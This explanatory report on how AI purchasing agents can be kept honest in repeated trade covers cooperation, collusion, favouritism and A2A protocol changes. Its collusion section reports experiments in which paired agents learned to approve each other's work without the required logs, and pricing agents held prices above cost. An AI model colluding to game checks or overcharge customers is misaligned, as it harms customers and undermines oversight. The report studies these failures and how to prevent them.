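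Insurance covers losses but doesn't necessarily prevent them. With a 14% chance of a bad delivery, an insurer that made up the full $250 difference would have to charge about $35 per order. That would leave the buyer a certain profit of about $15, roughly what it can expect to average without insurance, before the insurer adds its own costs. Insurance gives the supplier a reason to improve only if the supplier pays the premium and the premium rises with each bad delivery. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate fraud, but they may find it as hard as the buyer does to tell fraud from software errors. They also depend on most customers not claiming at once, but a fault in one popular model could cause claims from every company that uses it.

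The buyer can also share more of its gains with the supplier. This can't work for a single order, because a full delivery creates only $150 for the two companies together and the supplier can get $300 by cheating. It helps a little in repeated trade. If the buyer pays $20 more per order, the supplier earns $120 honestly or $320 by cheating, and the minimum p falls from 0.22 to 0.19. The buyer would give up 40% of its profit to check slightly fewer deliveries, which makes sense only if checking is expensive.

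### What language models did in experiments

All these calculations assume players that pursue their own interests and reason correctly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond as such players would. It used four games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared pot. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and had different models play each other.

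They then added one mechanism at a time:

- With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With a mediator or a contract, each player proposed one, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. The contracts moved points between players depending on what they did.

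In the table, 0% is what players would earn if everyone cheated, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. For the second column of figures, the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. They didn't calculate this second figure for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average result | After users switch models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
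| None | 7% | 2% | GPT-5.2, 14% | GPT-4o, −13% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | Gemini without reasoning, 65% | GPT-4o, 50% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – | Qwen3-30B, 40% | Gemini without reasoning, 20% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – | Qwen3-30B, 32% | Gemini without reasoning, 9% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | Gemini with reasoning, 87% | GPT-4o, 24% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | Gemini without reasoning, 114% | GPT-4o, 45% |

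Without a mechanism, the newer models cheated almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Contracts worked best, largely because one good proposal was usually enough and the other players accepted it. Gemini could score above 100% because contracts can move points between players. Claude scored only 56% with contracts, partly because it was sometimes too generous to players that cheated.

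Contracts would probably work less well in real trade than they did in the experiment. The game software recorded every action and moved the points automatically, but the coffee buyer may not notice a short delivery or be able to prove it. The experiment shows that models can write and accept sensible contracts, but not that anyone can enforce them outside the game.

The result for repetition is more useful to the buyer and supplier, because repetition needs no outside enforcer. When users moved to models that earned more, cooperation became almost universal. This finding assumes that companies can see which models earn more, but it suggests that competition between models favours honest dealing where a suitable mechanism exists. Without such a mechanism, the same competition made results slightly worse.

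### Why reputation worked in some experiments and not others

Reputation worked poorly in *CoopEval*. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and results got worse when models had more information about the past. Two other experiments had much better results.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, ran groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents. Some initially preferred the common good and others their own gain. The agents recorded their impressions of one another, passed on gossip and could stop dealing with agents they distrusted. In the last five rounds, 93% of choices in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, compared with 9% in groups without the reputation system. The figures were 85% and 19% in a voluntary energy-saving programme, and 98% and 17% in an investment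 game.

Gossip contributed little to this. Without gossip, cooperation was still 90%, 81% and 96%. Cooperation fell to 46%, 29% and 26% when agents could gossip but didn't form reputations. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it probably gave little warning about bad partners. Some agents were cooperative from the start, so the experiment is better evidence that reputation can protect cooperation than that reputation can create it.

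Zhu and colleagues started with purely self-interested agents and set up a game in which no two agents met twice. After each round, the receiving agent posted a public comment about its partner, choosing one of five tones. Without comments, six of the eight models never cooperated. With comments, cooperation reached 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, 99% for GPT-4o mini and 98% for o4-mini. It was lower for Qwen3-235B (69%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (60%), and the results for those two varied widely over only five runs. Most models also did better than a pair of attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else, because agents compared the comments with their own experience.

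When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance which number meant good. ERC-8004's ratings have a similar problem because they use mixed scales.

Gossip mattered far more to Zhu's agents than to Ren's, probably because Zhu's agents had no other way to learn about a new partner. *CoopEval* gave players lists of past actions without comments and didn't let them refuse a partner. Either difference could explain why reputation failed there, but the three experiments differ in too many ways for us to be sure. The buyer is safer using a system that explains each bad rating and keeping the right to refuse a supplier.

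The experiments also help resolve a disagreement about whether better reasoning makes models more selfish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game where players pay into a shared pot, in which OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated far less than some traditional models. But Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated when they could gain from it later and otherwise cheated, while some of the other models cooperated even when doing so left them worse off. If that pattern holds for newer models, good incentives will matter more as models improve.

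### Letting agents make and enforce the rules

Agents could also write their own rules. Rehm had five agents share a simulated fishery, propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of communities that couldn't make laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When there weren't enough fish to feed everyone, the survival rates were 2.5% with lawmaking and 0% without. A reserve fund at the start raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because agents could then share out the money instead of expelling someone.

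The agents often proposed expelling a member, but when a proposal's preview named the member who would be expelled, they passed it only 1.6% of the time. In a separate test, the same law passed 8% of the time if it would immediately remove a named agent, and 55% of the time if the removal would come later. Expulsion from a fishery is much harsher than losing a deposit, but the result is a reason to agree on penalties before anyone knows who will face them.

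Enforcement also burdens whoever carries it out. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which an agent must give up some of its own payoff to punish another. Among simple programmed agents, cooperation faded once the researchers turned punishment off. A company that reports a bad supplier similarly spends its own time on a warning that mostly benefits others, so a platform may have to pay for such reports or make them compulsory.

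It is hard to know how far any of these results apply outside games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The results varied even between runs of the same model. The paper also points out that experimenters tell agents exactly what is at stake, whereas a deployed agent's priorities come from its instructions and training. A purchasing agent told to "get a good price and treat suppliers fairly" isn't told how many points each outcome is worth.

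### When agents cooperate against their customers

Collusion is the opposite failure, in which the agents' incentives align with each other at customers' expense. The calculation for repeated trade shows that this can happen without any agreement. Suppose two coffee suppliers charge a high price and each makes $100 a week. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes nearly all of the $200 that week, but its rival then cuts prices too and neither makes a profit again. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting if 100/(1 − δ) ≥ 200, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Honest delivery required a δ of at least 2/3, so a market stable enough to keep suppliers honest is also stable enough for them to overcharge.

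*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how simple learning programs can reach high prices in this way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a market where high prices should be especially hard to maintain, because two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one won every customer. Most standard learning programs eventually lowered prices to near cost.

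The prices the language models set depended on how the researchers had set up the agents. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods. In some markets where the agents had different set-ups, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. So an investigator who examined only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of high prices.

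These were simulations, and high prices alone don't prove an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. But *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automated pricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, which means many sellers' programs already set prices against one another.

Once agents have learned to collude, it can be hard to stop them. In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each checked a different piece of computer code for bugs, then approved or rejected the other's check. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, but the logs were far too long for the messages the agents could send. Approving anyway usually earned more points, and pairs of agents learned to do so. Cahyono then changed one thing at a time, with 15 pairs for each of three 2026 models:

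| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: both agents still approved | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memories wiped, no rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem either. If rewards had stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still approved 56% to 99% of work without a full log. If rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to approve such work too. Pairs with one experienced GPT-6-Luna agent were colluding within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. Using a newcomer from another company didn't prevent the collusion.

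This is a problem for agents in different groups, because a company can wipe only its own agent's memory. The experiment isn't a close match for price-fixing, though. The agents faced a rule they couldn't satisfy, and some of their approvals look more like a practical shortcut than a conspiracy. Cahyono tried to repeat the test with pricing agents, but the new agents had no habit of competing, so there was no baseline for judging the experienced ones.

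The most effective safeguard in the experiment was letting agents send complete logs, which removed the cause of the collusion. Former colluders then approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The equivalent in a market might be to limit how much pricing agents see of their rivals' prices, but the limit would have to apply to every seller. In one of Bichler's mixed markets, prices stayed high even though one of the two agents couldn't see the other's prices.

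A ban on collusion in an agent's prompt is weak protection. Cahyono reports that in simulated markets where firms chose how much to sell, a rule that appeared only in the prompt was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and concluded that reading agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Deposits may help, since earlier work that Cahyono reviews found that agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught. Monitoring by a platform helps only if the platform doesn't profit from high prices. *Institutional AI* describes research in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

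The buyer can also protect itself by placing fewer, larger orders. If it combines ten weekly orders into one, δ falls from 0.9 to about 0.35, which is below the 1/2 that the two suppliers need to keep prices high, but also below the 2/3 needed to keep a supplier honest. The buyer would have to replace the lost incentive with a bond. The gain from cheating on the larger order is about $2,000, so with a 25% chance of detection the bond would have to be $8,000.

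## How AI agents treat insiders and outsiders

A good agreement gives both companies a reason to deal honestly, but a company's agent can still undo it by favouring its own side. Suppose the buyer has a sister company that sells coffee for $1,050 an order, while the supplier charges $1,000. If the buyer's agent prefers the sister company's agent because they share a company name, the buyer pays $50 too much per order. The supplier also has less reason to be honest. With δ at 0.9, it stood to lose $900 of future profit by cheating. If one future order in five goes to the sister company instead, that falls to $720, and the buyer has to catch 28% of short deliveries, rather than 22%, to keep the supplier honest.

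Some evidence suggests that language models may show favouritism. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences, such as one beginning "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had no training as assistants, favoured their own group and disparaged others, and so did some of the models with further training. This task is very different from deciding who gets an order.

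*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the minimal-group task, which psychologists use to study how people treat insiders and outsiders. The researcher assigns people at random to groups with meaningless names and asks them to divide resources between a member of their own group and a member of another. People often favour their own group, even though they know only which group each recipient belongs to.

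### Labels and shared history

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) adapted this task for fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each of the core societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions under conditions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see the log or the group labels. Favouritism is the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider.

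In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the costly version it could keep as many as it liked. With no history to go on, GPT-4.1 mini gave the insider 6.2 points more than the outsider in the free version, but only 1.8 points more in the costly version. Across the twelve models with a clear label effect, the median gap fell from about 6 points to about 2.

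By contrast, shared history increased favouritism more when giving was costly. For GPT-4.1 mini, seeing the log of the ten rounds added 0.4 points of favouritism when giving was free and 3.8 points when it was costly. In the costly version, history added about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It probably added little in the free version because the models already gave insiders most of the points based on the label alone.

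History also affected how agents treated strangers. When two newcomers joined with group labels but no record, agents on most models favoured the one with their own label, and more strongly than they would have without the log. If this happens in trade, other agents will treat a supplier's newest agent according to how its colleagues have behaved.

Hiding the labels did not always remove the favouritism, because agents could still recognise individual names from the log. When Chen hid the labels and gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. Deleting group labels from a company's messages may therefore do little to reduce favouritism if its agents can work out the groups from the names.

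### Copying what the group does

To find out why history matters, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured its own members, in another everyone shared evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured its own members, but the insider the agent could choose had always been stingy to it and the outsider had always been generous.

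The table shows how much seven of the models then favoured the insider. A negative number means the outsider got more. Giving left the agent with less, and the final choice showed no labels, but the agent could recognise the candidates from the log.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone shared evenly | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
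| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared after even sharing and reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have seen, since an agent with a fixed loyalty to its group would not respond this way. In the fourth script, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the stingy insider. An individual's good record can therefore matter more than its group, but only if the model keeps track of individuals. Showing the labels in this test made some mid-sized models shift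 back towards favouring their own group.

In societies that built their own history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had started every game with an even split, so its history contained only even splits. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured insiders by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the 18 models that copied generosity towards outsiders but mostly didn't copy favouritism towards insiders.

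These results suggest how a small bias could grow. A label worth two points biases the first decisions, the log records those decisions, and the agents copy them. Equal treatment at the start could persist in the same way. The early rounds therefore matter more than the money at stake in them would suggest.

One good or bad act affects how agents treat a group much less. Chen expected agents to treat an insider's whole group better after the insider won a prize and shared it, but the sharing made almost no difference. When a member cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 models gave the cheat nothing, while their treatment of the other members changed by less than a point. One free delivery after a bad month probably won't make a buyer's agent treat the supplier's other agents better.

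### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested what happens when a group mistreats one of its own members. After ten ordinary rounds, two named insiders mistreated the agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. In a questionnaire, agents on all 15 OpenAI models then rated their attachment to their own group below their attachment to the other group. On 12 of the models, agents also gave less to insiders other than the two attackers, mostly by keeping the points for themselves. Neither the ratings nor the giving had recovered three rounds after the mistreatment stopped.

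In three separate sets of runs, the two attackers apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. All three responses made agents favour insiders more. The reprimand had the largest effect on 14 of the 15 models, while apology and restitution were about equal. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, agents on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured insiders by 9.3 points if the group had reprimanded the attackers, compared with 6.9 if the attackers had returned the points, 6.1 if they had apologised and 2.3 if nobody had done anything. However, even after a reprimand, the stronger models still gave the attackers themselves almost nothing.

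In the experiment, the reprimand came from the victim's own group, so it is an inference that a reprimand could also repair relations between two companies. If the supplier's agent cheats the buyer, the nearest equivalent is for the supplier or its other agents to condemn the cheating publicly. This might work, since it would show the buyer's agent how the supplier's group normally behaves. But the reprimand in the experiment may also have shown the victim that it still belonged to its group, and the supplier can't reassure the buyer's agent in this way because that agent was never part of the supplier's group.

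In the experiment, mistreatment by the other group increased GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own group by 2.4 points and reduced GPT-5.1's by 2.0 points. The experiment included no attempts to repair the mistreatment, so there is no direct evidence yet on which kind of repair works best between groups.

A reprimand is also easy to fake, because a dishonest supplier can tell its other agents to condemn the cheating and then cheat again. Restitution at least returns the buyer's money. The models' refusal to forgive would be a problem when the short delivery was an honest mistake, so the buyer's staff should decide whether to resume trade, rather than the agent.

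### When labels still cause trouble

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about Chen's results, which suggest that bare labels are fairly harmless once agents have something to lose from their decisions. In the study, 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played two games. In one, they had to agree on a leader, and in the other, on which members to remove. Agents gained nothing by siding with their own family, and the whole group failed if it could not agree in time.

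When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions along family lines. This happened in all 24 tests with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them. Groups with true labels needed about 30% more rounds and generated about 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers swapped the family names or replaced them with colours.

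The two studies are compatible. An agent lost no points by voting for a member of its own family, much as in Chen's free version, and the games could last 20 rounds or more, so agents could copy factional behaviour as it developed. But the factions harmed the group as a whole. An agent may therefore ignore a loss to the whole group, even if it responds to a loss of its own.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the model family from the agents while the software that routes their messages keeps a record of it. The buyer could hide company names in a similar way. Ordinary code can check the supplier's credentials, then pass the offer to the language model with a neutral reference number and the supplier's delivery record. The agent would still see that this bidder did 18 of 20 jobs well, but not whether it belonged to a sister company.

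Group labels also affect whom agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 models answer questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group. It fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group, though ignoring these outsiders was useful only because they were wrong.

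More worryingly, when one outsider gave the correct answer and the insiders were all wrong, the models adopted the insiders' mistake 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody had objected. If several of the buyer's agents misread a delivery date, a correction from the supplier's agent could make the mistake harder to fix. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects. Even with no labels, it halved how often they adopted the mistake, to 6.7%, so it seems worth the extra computing for important orders.

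A flattering label alone can mislead an agent. When Soffer and colleagues described the seven participants as "safety-aligned" without giving evidence, the models followed the participants' wrong answer 19.6% of the time. A similar unverified claim in an Agent Card might have the same effect on a language model that reads it.

### Why the usual logs can miss it

Favouritism can be hard to spot because the agents may never do anything hostile. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran simulations of 500 turns with 20 agents on six small models. On each turn, one agent chose an action towards another, such as a compliment, an offer to cooperate or a criticism. Agents treated insiders better when group labels were visible, but not when they were hidden.

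When labels were visible, agents gave more of their friendly actions to insiders and more of their neutral ones to outsiders, but criticism and gossip did not increase on any model. One Llama model gave compliments on about 85% of its turns, and its rate was about 12 percentage points higher for insiders. An auditor who counted the types of action without recording who received them would probably miss this difference.

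When Lee made agents compete for scarce help by allowing each one only two of the most valuable actions in every ten turns, the bias did not increase significantly on any model, and it shrank on some. This fits Chen's finding that labels matter less when giving leaves the giver with less, although Lee's agents could still give unlimited compliments.

### What agents say about trust

An agent can give a misleading answer when asked whether it trusts a counterparty, though asking is simpler than watching how it behaves. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared three measures of trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They gave the models a psychological questionnaire, offered them investments that depended on a partner's honesty, and tested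 how easily a partner could change their answers to questions.

Before each test, the researchers tried to build trust, for example through three rounds of small talk. Some of these attempts raised models' reported trust. But the attempts that raised it most were often not the ones that most increased investment or persuasion, and in some comparisons the relationship was clearly negative. Chen found a similar gap between what agents said and what they did. When another group mistreated the agents' group and a neutral third group was available, no agents on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would leave, but all of them left when they could give up three points to do so.

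Small talk also made models easier to persuade. On disputed yes-or-no questions, it raised the share of changed answers by about 16 to 18 percentage points, even though the partner's argument was identical. A seller's agent could exploit this by chatting about digital art before it names a price. The buyer can reduce the risk by accepting offers only through a form with fixed fields, though this makes negotiation somewhat less flexible.

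The models generally invested a smaller share of a $100,000 budget than of a $10 one, and at the higher stakes friendly conversation made DeepSeek-V3 invest even less. A test with trivial sums may therefore overstate how readily an agent will trust someone with a real order. The exact figures may not apply to two companies using different current models, because the models in this study are now old and both sides of every conversation used the same one.

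### How far to believe simulated societies

There are good reasons to doubt this kind of experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) checked 576 simulation studies against six requirements, such as that the agents should not be able to guess what the experiment is testing and that their instructions should not tell them to show the behaviour under study. It found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one requirement. Six recent models, given only the instructions from each study, guessed its purpose 65.2% of the time.

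The researchers also repeated five experiments with better controls. In one, groups of three agents had seemed to settle into the patterns of friends and enemies that a well-known theory predicts. These patterns appeared in 61% of cases when the prompt spelled out who liked whom, but in 34% when agents had to work it out from conversation. Effects in three other experiments also shrank or disappeared. Only the fifth, about how social networks grow, gave much the same result as before.

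The audit is mainly a warning against using agents as stand-ins for people, but the buyer wants to know how the agents themselves behave. If an agent favours insiders because it has read about favouritism, the buyer still loses $50. However, an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real trade, in which case the test would not predict its behaviour well.

Chen replies that an agent reciting the textbook result would always favour its own group, whereas these agents favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the agents may still have guessed from ten rounds of perfectly regular behaviour that the experimenter wanted them to continue the pattern. Real trading records are much less regular, so the scripted histories may exaggerate how closely agents copy one another.

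The study has other limits. Agents in one society share a history, so each society counts as one observation, and most conditions had only four to eight societies. That is enough to detect a six-point effect, but not to determine whether apology or restitution works better. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero, though on the nine stronger models it stayed above two points under all four wordings. The "cost" was only a number of points, which an agent has no use for, while a real order involves prices, deadlines and a principal's instructions.

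The broad finding about history is still fairly credible for the stronger models, because it held when the wording changed and also appeared on Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect sizes are too uncertain to predict how much a particular purchasing agent would overpay.

### Testing a mixed group

The buyer therefore needs its own test, which should include both its agents and the supplier's. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, show in theory why testing one agent alone isn't enough. In their model, 100 agents, each a simple learning program, exchange opinions and trust those they agree with. Some are biased, and interpret messages from one group as closer to their own views than they really are. The population may divide along group lines or into camps unrelated to the groups, depending on how strong the bias is and how many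 agents have it. Testing a single agent could reveal its bias but not how the population would divide.

GPT-6 Astra treated insiders and outsiders equally when it worked with copies of itself, but the scripts suggest that it would start to favour insiders if it worked with agents that already did so.

Suppose the supplier also has a shop of its own. Coffee is short, and its agent has ten bags to divide between the shop and the buyer, which have each ordered ten and pay the same price. It can also hold bags back to sell later at a higher price, so giving them to either side has a cost. If the agreement provides for joint evaluation, the two companies can run a test like this:

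1. Start with empty logs and the mix of agents that will work together in practice.
2. Run the same decisions with true labels, with no labels, and with the two labels swapped.
3. Record how many bags each side gets in every round, starting with the first.
4. Repeat the whole test with fresh logs, perhaps 20 times for each set of labels, and treat each run as one observation.

If the shop gets seven bags and the buyer three, and swapping the labels reverses the split, the label is causing the difference. If the shop still gets seven after the swap, the agent is probably responding to something else that may be legitimate, such as a better payment record. A gap that starts at one bag and widens over the next few rounds suggests that the agents are copying one another. The early rounds need close attention because two of Chen's models reached their full level of favouritism after only two rounds.

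If the test finds a widening gap, the supplier could fix the first ten allocations at five bags each to give the agents an even-handed history to copy. In Chen's scripts, such a history reduced favouritism to between 0 and 1.6 points on every model. Nobody has yet shown that this works between companies, so the companies should repeat the test afterwards. The buyer's choice between a $1,000 offer and a $1,050 one is easier to protect, because ordinary code can pick the cheapest offer from a qualified seller without showing a language model who made it.

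## Keeping trust when protocols, models or keys change

A test result or delivery record is evidence about the agents that produced it. If the supplier later updates its software, replaces its language model or sells its business, some of that evidence no longer applies. The buyer has to work out which evidence each change affects. If it discards everything, it loses evidence that is still good, and if it ignores the change, it trusts an unfamiliar agent or owner because of a predecessor's record.

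### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What earlier trust still supports | What the buyer has to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | The supplier moves to a new version of A2A | The supplier is honest and its agent does good work | Whether both sides' software reads the new messages correctly |
| Meaning of terms | The supplier starts counting coffee in crates instead of bags | The supplier is who it claims to be and has dealt honestly | Whether both sides mean the same thing by an order |
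| Model or instructions | The supplier puts a new language model behind its agent | The supplier is honest, and the contract still binds it | How the agent behaves |
| Keys or owner | The supplier replaces a signing key, or another company buys the supplier | After a key change, everything, if the old key vouches for the new one. After a sale, perhaps the quality of the software | Who controls the agent, and whether a new owner is honest |

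An upgrade often combines changes to protocols, models or keys. A supplier that rewrites its ordering software for a new protocol may install a newer model at the same time. If orders then go wrong, neither the supplier nor its customer can easily tell which change was responsible, so their agreement should ask for one change at a time where possible.

### A2A's move from 0.3 to 1.0

*A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers by Ghumare (2026), says the text of A2A 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. The new version changed the names and layout of many parts of a message.

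| Part of the exchange | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the Agent Card | One `url` field | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces`, with an address and protocol version in each entry |
| Command to send a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Text inside a message | Labelled `"kind": "text"` | No label, because the field name `text` identifies it |
| Status of a finished job | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |

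A protocol update can rename a status without changing what it means, but software that looks for the exact old name may miss the new one. If a supplier's agent reports an order for 18 bags of coffee as `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` while the buyer's older program is waiting for `completed`, the program may wait forever. A badly designed program may treat the order as failed and place it again.

Old and new versions will coexist for a long time because most developers rely on software development kits (SDKs), ready-made libraries that are released at different times. The second part of the guide, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* series, notes that the JavaScript kit was not ready until 22 July, four months after the specification. According to the Java project Quarkus, the Java kit's developers at first decided not to support version 0.3 at all, though a later Quarkus announcement describes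 modules for both versions. Version labels can also be misleading, as in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents an Agent Card with the old layout despite the "v1" in its name.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, tested old and new clients with an old server, a new server, and a new server in compatibility mode. Of the six pairs, only the old client and the new server without compatibility mode failed, because the client looked for `url` in the Agent Card and stopped when the field was missing. This failure is fairly safe, since the client never sends an order. A client that has saved the address and doesn't reread the card would instead get a version error from the server, the failure Ghumare describes.

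Compatibility mode is off by default. To turn it on, the supplier has to change a server setting, list both versions in its card, and update any copies of the card that other platforms keep, such as the one in Google's Gemini Enterprise. The test is encouraging, but its agent only returned a greeting, so it doesn't show that compatibility mode would preserve an order with a deadline and a cancellation window.

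Some problems appear only when the agent is running. Version 1.0 servers reject some message sequences that 0.3 servers accepted, such as a status update that arrives before the task it refers to. Ghumare calls this the most common break in real migrations.

*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* recommends migrating in three stages. Developers first make their software read both formats, then send the new one while still reading the old, and finally drop the old one. During the second stage, old clients can't read the replies they get in the new format. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to handle each request by the rules of the version the client asked for, so the supplier should keep sending 0.3 replies to 0.3 clients.

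The two documents also use different names for progress reports, which are `taskStatusUpdate` in at least one published copy of the migration guide and `statusUpdate` in the specification. Software written from the guide would miss every progress report, so developers should work from the specification.

### Agreeing on a version

A2A has no back-and-forth negotiation. The two sides settle on a version like this:

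1. The buyer's software fetches the Agent Card and reads the supplier's list of connections.
2. It chooses the first connection on the list that it supports.
3. It sends the version number with every request, in a line called `A2A-Version`. If the number is missing, the server assumes 0.3.
4. The server follows that version's rules or returns an error, which can list the versions it does support.

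Only the first two parts of the version number matter here, so version 1.0.1, which Kang and Diponegoro date to May 2026, counts as 1.0. ADK-Rust's adk-server 0.8.4, a published server library, implements these steps. It accepts versions 0.3 and 1.0 and returns an error for anything else.

In a downgrade attack, someone tricks two parties into using an older, weaker version of a protocol even though both support a newer one. For example, an attacker could remove 1.0 from the supplier's list so that the client uses 0.3. A 0.3 card can specify a login method, removed in 1.0, that exposes the user's password.

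TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had the same problem much earlier. In TLS, both sides compute a code from the full record of their opening messages, including the versions they offered. If an attacker has removed an option along the way, the codes don't match and the connection fails. But this protects only the connection, so it doesn't help if the attacker has changed the card on the supplier's website.

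Signing the card helps, because the supplier's signature covers the list of versions. However, the attacker has several ways around it:

- Signing is optional, so the attacker can delete the signature and present an unsigned card.
- The signing rules don't require an expiry date, so an old card with a valid signature may still pass.
- A card can give the web address of the key for checking it. If the buyer's software trusts any such address, the attacker can sign a false card with its own key.

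The buyer's software should therefore remember which suppliers sign their cards, and it should accept keys only from an agreed source. It should also refuse any version below an agreed minimum, even if the card looks genuine.

The specification advises clients that need the latest features not to fall back to older versions automatically, because they could lose functions without noticing. The advice also protects against downgrade attacks. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to rules, is more permissive. A caller that meets an unfamiliar version of its extension can either fall back to the highest version both sides support or decline. Falling back is reasonable if that version meets the buyer's minimum. Otherwise the buyer should decline, since a late coffee order usually does less harm than a stolen password.

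### Replacing keys

Companies replace their signing keys regularly, so that a thief can't use a stolen key for long. An A2A card can carry several signatures to make this easier. A routine replacement works as follows:

1. The supplier creates a new key and announces its public half in a statement signed with the old key.
2. It waits until every partner has had time to fetch the new public key, and signs its card with both keys in the meantime.
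3. It starts signing everything with the new key alone.
4. Once the last credential signed with the old key has expired, the partners stop accepting the old key.

How long the old and new keys must overlap depends on how often partners fetch keys and how long credentials last. If partners fetch the supplier's keys once a day and its credentials last an hour, the supplier has to wait 24 hours before it relies on the new key alone. The partners then have to accept the old key for one more hour.

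Ending the overlap between old and new keys too early locks out honest partners. In 2017, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, delayed replacing that system's main security key by a year because some network operators' software hadn't picked up the new key.

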